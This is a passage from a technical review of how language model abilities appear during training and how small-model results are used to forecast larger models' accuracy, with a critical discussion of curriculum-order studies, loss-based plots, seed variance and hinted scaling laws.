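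Answer length alone cannot cause such a swap. If two tasks have the same steadily rising per-token accuracy p and differ only in answer length, the scores for the task with longer answers rise at the same checkpoint or later under all four rules. Tasks that swap order must differ in something other than length, such as the score at which they level off.

Each rule also has a weakness. An absolute threshold can't locate the rise for a task that never reaches it. A few lucky answers can determine when a task crosses a relative threshold, since half of a best score of 4% is only 2%. The steepest step depends on when developers saved checkpoints, because scores have more time to rise over a longer interval.

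### How far models agree on the order

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis", which holds that models acquire skills in a stable order and learn the parts of a task before the whole. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones that chain simple operations. For example, one composite task turns "run" into the gerund "running" and then capitalizes it to give "RUNNING". They scored about 20 checkpoints per model by exact match, using openly available models from four families, with sizes from 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

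Copying came first, followed by simple operations on letters and words, then translation, and finally multi-step arithmetic and most of the composites. To compare two models, Liu and colleagues used the rank correlation of their learning orders, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the 36 pairs among nine models:

| Rule | Mean | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
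|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

(The abstract gives a mean of 0.81, which comes from 45 pairs and a plain 80% threshold.)

Liu and colleagues suggest that an absolute threshold marks the point at which a computation starts to work, whereas a weak model can reach half of its best score without real competence. That is plausible, but part of the reason may also be that they put all the tasks a model never learned into one group at the end of its order. Tasks that involve spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout, so models that share these failures agree about the end of the order. Part of the 0.86 may therefore reflect agreement about which tasks are too hard.

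Some of the 50% crossings must also be due to chance. The suite includes logic tasks with 12 true-or-false questions each, and a model that guesses will score above 50% on one of these tasks at about 39% of checkpoints.

The order also mixes difficulty with answer length, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length. A tokenizer often keeps a common word such as "bonjour" in one or two tokens but splits "ruojnob" into more, so the reversed answers are probably longer in tokens as well as harder.

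Part of the hypothesis follows from multiplying step accuracies, without any theory of learning. If a model can get a composite task right only by getting both parts right, its score on the composite can't exceed its score on either part, so the composite can't pass an absolute threshold before either part does. In 54 of 76 cases, the order was as expected. In 19, the composite came before one of its parts, and in 3, all of which involved naming a first letter, it came before both.

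### What a reanalysis left standing

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines cases where a model scores higher on a composite task than on one of its components. At one checkpoint, an OLMo-2 model had 81% accuracy on a composite that combines the first letter with capitals, but 7% on the first letter alone. Wang attributes these reversals mainly to the simple tasks having stricter answer formats than their composites, not to the order in which the model learned them.

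Wang mainly wanted to know whether prerequisites explain why task order is similar across models. Wang used public data to compare four training runs on 29 tasks with 46 prerequisite links. For each pair of tasks, Wang counted how often the order was the same in two models. Random orders would match half the time. Under the area rule, the order matched 91% of the time for linked pairs and 78% of the time for unrelated pairs of simple tasks.

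But every linked pair includes a composite, and composites tend to come late regardless of their components. A fairer comparison holds the composite fixed. For the composite "translate into French and capitalize", it tests whether models agree more about its order relative to translation than relative to, say, plurals. The table gives the extra agreement on linked pairs in percentage points. The last column shows how much the result of the fairer comparison varied when Wang resampled the composites.

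| Rule | Against unrelated simple pairs | Same composite held fixed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% threshold | +25 | +9 | −11 to +28 |
| 50% threshold | +8 | +5 | −9 to +18 |
| 70% threshold | +8 | +2 | −10 to +10 |
| Steepest step | +28 | −7 | −18 to +3 |
| Area | +13 | +3 | −4 to +9 |

Thresholds of 40% and 60% produced the same pattern. The small advantage under the area rule is the most stable remaining result, since it stayed positive whichever of the four models Wang left out. It also remained after the removal of six composites whose extra operation does nothing, such as lowercasing a plural that is already lowercase. The threshold rows are much less reliable because only 11 to 17 of the 46 links gave a usable comparison in the first column.

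So these data give little support to the claim that prerequisites fix the order. There is more support for the broader finding that models learn tasks in a similar order, since the models agreed on more than three quarters of the unrelated pairs under the area rule. Both conclusions rest on only four runs, two of them from the same family.

### Loss as the horizontal axis

Scores plotted against training tokens are hard to compare across models of different sizes, because a large model learns more from the same text. Du and colleagues instead plot scores against pre-training loss, which can be the same for a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly. They ask whether two such models also have the same abilities.

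Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text and used the same tokenizer and architecture. On 12 tests, the checkpoints of all three fell on a common curve. The results of 28 smaller models also largely fell on common curves, whatever the model's size or amount of training.

Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published charts for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. On each test, most of the points fall on one curve shared by the LLaMA models. These points can't be placed on the curves for Du and colleagues' own models, because Meta used different text, and losses measured on different text or with different tokenizers aren't comparable.

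On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher pre-training loss and present in models with a lower one. The threshold of 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% on the correct token, applies only to their corpus and tokenizer.

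They also checked whether the cut-off in multiple-choice scoring had caused the flat stretch. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose, just as accuracy did. The Brier score, summed here over all four options, improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it got no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each option 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). So the early improvement came from the models becoming less falsely confident, as in the LaMDA results of Wei and colleagues.

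There was no such check for the word problems. GSM8K requires several written steps and a correct final number, so multiplying the success rates of the steps could by itself keep the score near zero for a long time. The evidence for a change beyond scoring therefore comes only from the two multiple-choice tests, where answer length doesn't affect the score.

Later work has narrowed what one can conclude from Du and colleagues' results. Zhao and colleagues, citing earlier research, connect the jump on MMLU with learning the multiple-choice format. A model that knows a fact but can't match it to the right answer letter would score at chance on all of Du and colleagues' metrics, including the continuous ones. Format can't fully explain the jump, though, because the reading test RACE uses similar prompts and the same models improved on it from the start. A sharp rise on MMLU also persisted across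 Wu and Lo's 56 models under a Brier score. Liu and colleagues cite three other papers for the view that loss doesn't directly track performance on particular tasks. That need not contradict Du and colleagues, who held the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

The random seed determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Averaging over runs with different seeds can hide jumps in their scores. If ten runs each go from 0% to 100% in a single step, the first at 100 billion tokens, the second at 200 billion and so on, their average rises steadily by 10 percentage points every 100 billion tokens. At 500 billion tokens the average is 50%, but five runs score 100% and the other five score 0%.

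Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each model size, in an experiment described in Berti and colleagues' survey. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answers written backwards and hints marking each digit's position, and then tested on 40-digit numbers. The runs split into failures and successes, so the most common score jumped at a certain model size even though the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose mostly gradually.

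The smallest models that succeeded had three layers, or two attention heads per layer when the team varied width. Most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size. On a counting task, the average across all runs fell as size increased over some ranges, although the average among successful runs kept rising.

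In principle, exact match alone could produce two clusters of scores from losses that have no clusters. Suppose the mean token loss varies between runs from 0.0001 to 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With 40-token answers, 31% of the runs would score below 10%, 36% would score above 90%, and the remaining third would fall in between.

Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by taking the largest loss on any token of each answer and averaging it over the problems. This score has no cut-off, and the runs still formed two clusters. They found the same pattern in language models when they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it further from 80 random starts. When 5% of the new training data came from MMLU, nearly all runs scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored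 close to 0%, while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The distribution of losses across runs also had two peaks at the 10% setting, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001).

This is the best evidence here for a change that scoring can't explain, but much of the change on MMLU is in following the format rather than knowing the answers. The experiments also compare finished runs that differ in size and data, so they don't show how quickly any one network moved from failure to success.

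The study of Pythia models with ten starting points per size found that abilities appeared abruptly and at random times within runs. Liu and colleagues, however, cite 50 additional Pythia runs in which the learning phases were consistent across seeds. These findings can both be true if learning follows broadly the same sequence in every run but the exact timing varies.

### A reported phase transition in a small model

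Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for abrupt changes during training. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict one character at a time, using about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare and five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

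Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The loss curves showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong conclude that the network reorganized itself abruptly, and that the shift is not an effect of the metric because several measures changed together.

The measures still partly depend on how they are scored. A word counts only if every character in it is right, which is the same rule as exact match on a short answer. Three-letter words can therefore become common quickly while the accuracy per character, and with it the loss, improves smoothly.

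Their main statistic has a similar problem. It is the variance of the number of correct words in 21-word windows, divided by the mean. For rare events at random times (a Poisson process), this ratio is 1. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 5% to 90%, the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.10 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.90 for incorrect ones. Any increase in the share of correct words, fast or slow, therefore produces the "dispersion flip" that Hong and Hong present as the signature of the transition.

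The arithmetic doesn't explain why several measures have a kink in the same narrow band, so something may well happen there. Greedy decoding, the paper's default, is one possible cause, because the output changes abruptly when one character overtakes another as the most probable. Hong and Hong leave open how their statistics relate to changes inside the network.

### Telling a scoring effect from a learned change

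The most direct check is to measure the loss on the answer tokens at every checkpoint. If exact-match scoring alone causes the jump in score, this loss falls smoothly across the jump. A sharp drop in the loss at the checkpoint where the score rises means that the model itself changed abruptly. The loss on general text is not a suitable substitute because one task contributes too little to it.

The scoring explanation also predicts that accuracy on longer answers rises later in training. If token loss falls as a power of training tokens with an exponent of 0.5, 20-token answers need 16 times as much training as 5-token answers to reach 50% accuracy. A sudden change in the model would instead raise accuracy at different lengths in the same interval. For example, if the model learns a method between two checkpoints and its token loss drops from 0.5 to 0.005, accuracy rises from 8% to 98% on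 5-token answers and from 0.005% to 90% on 20-token answers. Zhao and colleagues' addition test can't show this difference because it used only one length, 40 digits.

Several runs with different seeds are needed to tell whether a jump in scores is typical of the task or happened by chance in one run. Ten may be too few, because if a fifth of all runs succeed, a set of ten will contain no successes about 11% of the time.

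An internal measure would be most useful if it changed before the score did. In the parity example from *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the weights on the relevant bits grow while the error is still flat. Liu and colleagues predicted a composite task's learning curve from the internal activity it shares with other tasks, explaining 68 to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But they extracted that activity only from prompts the model had answered correctly, so researchers can't use it to predict a skill the model doesn't yet have. To do that, they would need a measure they can compute while the model still fails, and they would have to choose it before they know when the score rises.

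## Forecasting a large model's accuracy from small models

Researchers can test any explanation of a scaling curve by using it to forecast a larger model's score. The test is strictest when they commit to the forecast before anyone scores that model. Many published forecasts are instead backtests, in which researchers leave an existing large model's score out of the fit and then compare the extrapolation with it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* repeats this with fewer and fewer of the larger models in the fit, which shows how far ahead a scaling law forecasts accurately. But researchers who already know the large model's score may choose a formula that suits it, even unintentionally.

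### From compute to loss to accuracy

Small models' loss falls smoothly with scale even when their scores are near zero, so the two-stage method starts by forecasting loss. Researchers fit a curve to the losses in a scaling ladder (a series of models trained by one recipe at increasing scale) and extend it to the large model. They then use an S-shaped curve to convert the forecast loss into an accuracy. The loss may come from general text or from the benchmark's own reference answers. Du and colleagues' plots of scores against loss correspond to the second stage alone.

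Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs has a loss of 1.30, and the part of the loss above a floor of 0.30 shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that accuracy depends on the loss as follows:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\text{loss}-0.70)/0.05}}$$

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.30 | 0.0006% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.10 | 0.03% |
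| 10²¹ | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 10²² | 0.81 | 10% |
| 10²³ | 0.71 | 45% |

If the true loss at 10²³ FLOPs is 0.73 instead of 0.71, the accuracy is 35% instead of 45%. A 3% error in the loss therefore changes the accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Fitting the S-shaped curve is harder still. On a test of 1,000 questions, the three smallest models would typically get 0, 0 and 8 right, and many different curves pass close to those scores. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fitting the curve to stronger existing models.

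For exact match with a single acceptable answer and equally hard questions, the chain rule already supplies the second stage, $e^{-L\ell}$ with ℓ for the mean token loss, so there is nothing to fit. If the forecast loss is too high by δ, the forecast accuracy is the true accuracy multiplied by $e^{-L\delta}$. Here the true loss is 0.010 and the forecast is 0.012:

| Answer length L | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Forecast divided by truth |
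|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 94.2% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 81.9% | 78.7% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 36.8% | 30.1% | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.67% | 0.25% | 0.37 |

The relative error keeps growing as answers get longer. The error in percentage points peaks near 37% accuracy, then shrinks because the predicted and actual accuracy both approach zero. Forecasting a score of 37% to within 5 points requires knowing the token loss to within about 0.027 for 5-token answers, 0.007 for 20-token answers and 0.0014 for 100-token answers.

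### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, the set of programming problems that Hu and colleagues later used to test PassUntil. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and says that it successfully predicted the pass rate on a subset of the problems. With C for training compute, the law is

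$$-\text{mean}(\ln \text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where the mean runs over the problems, and α and k are fitted constants. This is the basic law with compute in place of parameters, and it needs no separate forecast of the loss.

Averaging logarithms gives much more weight to hard problems than averaging pass rates does. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but the mean logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so the law can't include problems that the small models never solve, and can't be used to forecast when a large model will start solving them. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual problem occasionally gets worse as models grow.

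Meta used both stages in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It first fitted a linear relation between training compute and the normalized loss on a benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy, using its small models together with Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the forecast extended over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the flagship model's score.

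The Llama 2 models provided data for the part of the S-shaped curve that the small models couldn't reach. This works only if loss and accuracy are related in the same way in both generations, even though Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and data mix. The forecast extrapolates impressively far, but it covers only one benchmark, where answer length hardly matters.

### Multiple choice and direct fits

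Multiple-choice scoring makes the second stage harder because an answer counts as correct only if the correct option gets the most probability. A forecast can be right that a large model will put 40% on the correct option of every question and still leave its accuracy unknown. The model scores 100% if three wrong options share the rest equally, but 0% if one of them has 45%. The loss on the correct option determines accuracy only if the large model spreads the remaining probability much as the models used for the fit did. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calls for more work on evaluations whose scores researchers can predict from scale.

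*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits scores directly to compute, without first predicting the loss. This removes one source of error, but the small models must already score above chance. The PassUntil forecasts were also direct fits, but they used repeated sampling to make much lower scores usable.

A direct fit also assumes that every model learns from the same kind of text. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources but different proportions of web text, code and mathematics. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tasks such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares datasets using over 500 trained models and two-stage forecasts. Models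 trained on documents selected for their resemblance to benchmark questions needed 2.1 times less compute to match the accuracy of models trained on a strong existing dataset.

The best selection also changed with scale, from the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOPs to the top 30% at 10²³. If a developer adjusts the selection at each scale, the models in the ladder no longer share a single recipe. Keeping it fixed gives a cleaner forecast, but the large model will be worse than one trained on the best selection for its scale.

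### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a score follows the loss closely enough to extrapolate. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. In the best case, scores plotted against an exponential of the loss form a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted such a line closely. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

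This percentage measures how well a line fits one collection of tasks, though later papers sometimes miscite it as the share of forecasts that succeed. A task whose score rises along an S-shaped curve counts as irregular, even though the two-stage method is designed for such curves. Still, a forecaster who sees only the flat start of the curve can't tell whether a rise will follow.

Small changes in the setup altered the trends. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured their loss on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which dataset looked better. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes more code, which lowers its models' loss on code without making them better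 at the task. This shifts their whole curve sideways.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and showed three whose trends differed between them. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study, which used fewer answer options, and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the study whose models covered a wide range of losses. Some of the original 46 tasks that showed no trend might therefore show one over a wider range of losses.

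### Weighting the tokens that matter

The average loss weights every token equally, although a few tokens may decide whether an answer is right. Ge and colleagues give each token its own weight and relate the weighted loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. To find the weights, they add one trainable layer to a frozen language model, then alternate between fitting the curve and adjusting the layer to reduce the remaining error in the curve's accuracy predictions. The procedure needs only 550 example texts, and they tested it on more than 50 open models.

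They report mean squared errors on the order of 0.001 on six benchmarks, a typical miss of about 3 percentage points. A layer of this kind usually has more parameters than there were models to fit it on, so a close fit to those models would be weak evidence that it can predict accuracy. They fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones, which is a fairer test. However, the method covers only the second stage, because it uses token losses measured on the large model.

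In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with other measures. They pass an expert's solution through a model and record the model's prediction at each token. For every token they compute ten quantities, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five or how uncertain the model is. They average each quantity across tokens in eight ways, for example by giving rare words more weight, which gives 80 proxy metrics. Two small models that could never produce the solution can still differ measurably in how well they predict its tokens.

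A forecasting experiment used checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A curve predicting accuracy from a proxy was fitted to the first 80,000 training steps, then compared with the model's accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The mean error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points with the proxy, 5.9 with loss on web text as the predictor, and 5.5 with compute.

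The proxy was the best of the three predictors on only five of the ten tests. On ARC Easy it was off by 4.9 points while the prediction from loss was off by 0.1, and on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exact. No single proxy worked best on every test, so Patel and colleagues chose one for each test by how well it extrapolated within the early checkpoints. They showed that proxies follow power laws during training on six hard reasoning benchmarks, but they didn't forecast accuracy on those. The method is therefore untested on tasks with long answers where accuracy starts near zero, which matter most for this question.

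### A network that forecasts training runs

All these methods fix the shape of the curve in advance. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to extend accuracy curves. (This Hu is not the one behind PassUntil.) NeuNeu learned from 9,504 curves, which came from 144 training runs of open models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the accuracies so far, the amount of compute between them and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text, and it returns a range of likely future accuracies.

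In the tests, NeuNeu forecast the rest of each training run from its first fifth, with a mean error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from loss. The test runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one that wasn't a pure transformer. About 78% of the true scores fell within the range that should contain 80% of them. NeuNeu also picked the better of two training runs 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic curves.

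Hu, Pan and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. However, NeuNeu used the new run's early scores, while the logistic curves were fitted to other runs and didn't use those scores. A version of NeuNeu without token probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement. Early scores alone don't guarantee a good forecast, though, because an existing general-purpose network for learning curves also used them and did about as well as the logistic curves.

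This reliance on early scores is a weakness for tasks that show apparent emergence, because accuracy that stays at zero for the first fifth of a run gives almost no information about when it will rise. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, where even a weak model scores at chance or above. Hu, Pan and colleagues note that results may differ for tasks with generated answers.

### Giving small models part of the solution

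Near-zero scores are the starting point for van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make each problem easier by a controlled amount, measure how accuracy depends on both the help and the model's scale, and then calculate what a large model would score without help. The hint level H is 0 for the original test and rises with the amount of help. They used three kinds of hint:

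- *Truncation* puts the first part of a reference solution in the prompt, so H = 0.3 shows the first 30%.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words, so H = 0.3 leaves 30% of the words visible.
- *Logit mixing* lets a stronger teacher model influence every token the small model writes.

Truncation and masking use a solution with the final answer removed, so that a model can't copy it. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logits (its raw outputs before softmax) to the model's own at each token. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the model's logit is 2 higher for the wrong token while the teacher's is 3 higher for the right one. At temperature 1, the right token has a probability of 12% at H = 0, 38% at H = 0.5 and 73% at H = 1.

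van Adrichem and colleagues then fit one formula to all models and all hint levels:

$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\bigl(F,\; B+(A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\bigr)$$

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve. A is the ceiling, B is the lower end of the curve, and F is a floor where scores stay until the curve rises above it. Adding one unit of hint has the same effect as increasing scale by $\beta_2/\beta_1$ factors of ten.

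A simplified case with A = 1 and B = F = 0 shows why this helps. Suppose the quantity inside σ is −9 for an unaided model at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, each factor of ten in compute adds 2, and a full hint adds 8. Without hints, the models at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs score 0.01% and 0.09%, which a normal test can't distinguish. At H = 0.75, they score 5% and 27%. We can estimate the effect of compute from the difference between these scores, and the effect of the hint by comparing scores at different hint levels. We can then calculate that a model at 10²³ FLOPs will score 27% without a hint.

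### Why truncation helps mostly at the end

Masking raised accuracy steadily as H increased, but truncation barely changed accuracy until the hint contained most of the solution. Multiplying step accuracies explains this shape. Suppose a problem takes ten steps of working and one to give the answer. A hint can replace any of the first ten steps but not the last, so the model has 1 + 10(1 − H) steps left. With a constant step accuracy p, the success rates are as follows.

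| Share of working shown | Steps left | Success if p = 0.5 | Success if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.05% | 9% |
| 50% | 6 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 80% | 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 90% | 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 80% |

For the weaker model, showing half the working multiplies the success rate by 32, yet the curve still looks flat on a linear axis. Most of the visible gain comes from showing the last fifth. Masking probably raises the success rate earlier because it shows some words from every step, including the last ones, so it makes steps easier instead of removing them.

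Step counting also suggests that the joint law can only be approximate for truncation. If the loss per step falls as a power of compute, halving the number of steps left has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, however many steps remain. Going from 11 steps to 5.5 requires supplying 55% of the working, while going from 2 to 1 requires only the final 10%. Under the joint law, however, every tenth of the solution is worth the same multiple of compute. van Adrichem and colleagues found that lines of equal accuracy on a chart of scale against hint level were roughly parallel, and they also describe the law as an approximation.

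Even a complete solution didn't help the weakest models much. In the main pretraining test, models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% when they were given all the working and only had to state the answer. This limits what truncation can measure in very small models, because they may not be able to use the hint.

### The Delphi forecasts

That test used Delphi, an open scaling ladder with twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs and models of 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The models answered 256 word problems from GSM8K. Without hints, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5 and 2%, and the largest scored 25.9%. On an ordinary chart, this would look like an emergent ability. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with compute.

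The joint law, fitted with logit mixing to only the models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points across a thousandfold gap in compute. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOPs. When the fit included only the three smallest models, the ordinary curve's forecast was too high, as one would expect if near-zero scores hardly constrain the curve.

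The hinted forecast's success counts against the idea that GSM8K scores rose because of a new ability that appeared only above 10²⁰ FLOPs. If the larger models had begun to improve in a way the smaller ones showed no sign of, the forecast should have been too low. However, the evidence comes from one benchmark and one large model, and the result depended on averaging over training runs. The forecast used three random seeds at each of the smaller budgets, and its mean error over nine choices of which models to fit was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when only the original seed at each budget was used.

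Van Adrichem and colleagues used the same ladder to test the two-stage method directly, forecasting the loss on the written GSM8K solutions and converting it to accuracy. When they fitted both stages on the small models, the accuracy forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. They then added eleven stronger outside models, which determined the S-shaped curve well. But small errors in the loss forecast still caused large errors in accuracy, because the largest Delphi model lies close to the steepest part of that curve. Adding stronger models also requires that some already outperform the target, and a developer training the strongest model so far won't have any.

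### Other model families, and what counts as a hint

Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, so van Adrichem and colleagues could also apply them to released Qwen and Gemma models. They tested these models on competition problems from AIME and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The average of the two methods' forecasts was more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, including those on Delphi. The median error across all families and benchmarks fell from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve fitted to two Qwen2.5 models forecast an AIME score near 100% for the largest Qwen2.5 model, which scored 12%. The averaged forecast missed by 3 points.

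The ordinary curve is a weak baseline in such cases. It missed that Qwen2.5 model's accuracy by 21 points, while a forecast of 0% would have missed by only 12. The reduction in error to 4.3 points is real, but part of the gap between 4.3 and 21 comes from fitting the curve to scores that barely constrain it. On Delphi, when extrapolating more than tenfold, masking alone gave forecasts that were too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were too high, so their average did well partly because the errors happened to cancel.

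Making a test easier doesn't by itself provide useful information. Suppose software gives the model the correct answer with probability H. A model with an unaided accuracy of q scores H + (1 − H)q, so two models with q = 0 score the same at every hint level, however much they differ in skill. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved that if the hinted score depends only on the unaided score, hints can't improve a forecast. They also treated pass@k as a hint, with more tries in place of more information. Pass@k usually beat the ordinary curve but did worse than truncation and masking combined.

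Hints can also help rank weak models. On AIME, van Adrichem and colleagues selected seven models with true success rates from 0.06% to 0.81%, measured with 4,096 tries per problem. One hinted try per problem ranked them about as well as five ordinary tries. Loss on the reference solutions ranked models less well, and on HLE it did no better than chance, so it is risky to use one loss-to-accuracy curve for models from different families.

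### Limits of hinted forecasts

Every method needs a correct reference solution to each problem. For AIME and HLE, van Adrichem and colleagues generated the solutions with leading models and kept only the HLE questions for which they obtained a correct one. This leaves out problems that no available model can solve, where a forecast of a new ability would be most valuable. Human experts could write those solutions, but at considerable cost.

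The main results also leave out family-benchmark pairs in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. An appendix shows forecasts for some of the omitted pairs. A real forecaster couldn't exclude the all-zero cases, because nobody knows beforehand whether the largest model will still score zero. A method that often forecasts rises that don't happen would do badly on those cases.

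Logit mixing also requires the teacher to share a tokenizer with the models being tested. The Delphi teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full solution in its prompt. At high hint levels the teacher determines nearly every token, so the score is a poor measure of the model being tested. The same H can also be a stronger hint for a weaker model. In the Qwen2.5 family, small models had flatter logits. Where model and teacher disagreed at H = 1, the mixture favoured the teacher's token 51% of the time for the smallest model but only 37% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some smaller models therefore outscored larger ones. Rescaling the teacher's logits reduced the error for the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 points to 4.8, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose this correction after seeing the problem.

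All their forecasts are backtests, and they chose the form of the joint law after examining the hinted scores of every model, including the largest. Delphi is also their only ladder with a single training recipe. Forecasting a new ladder with the formula and hint settings fixed in advance would be a much stronger test.

### How the methods compare

The distances in the table measure different things. Proxy metrics and NeuNeu forecast later points in one training run, with a fixed number of parameters, while the other methods extrapolate to larger models. The errors also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

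| Method | What it needs | How far it extrapolated | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit to pass rates (GPT-4) | Problems that small models sometimes solve | Up to 1,000 times the compute | Can't include problems with a pass rate of zero |
| Two stages (Llama 3) | Loss on correct answers, plus older and stronger models | Four orders of magnitude in compute | Small loss errors become large accuracy errors on the steep part of the curve |
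| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions and early checkpoints | 18 times the training steps | Best proxy varies by task; largest miss 6.9 points |
| NeuNeu | Thousands of accuracy curves and the first fifth of the new run | Up to 5 times the compute | Little to go on if early scores are flat; tested only on classification |
| Truncation and masking | Reference solutions | Across released model families and Delphi | Weak models can't use the hints; on Delphi the two methods err in opposite directions |
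| Logit mixing | Reference solutions, a teacher with the same tokenizer and several seeds | 1,000 times the compute, within 3 points | Mean error of 10.2 points with one seed per budget |
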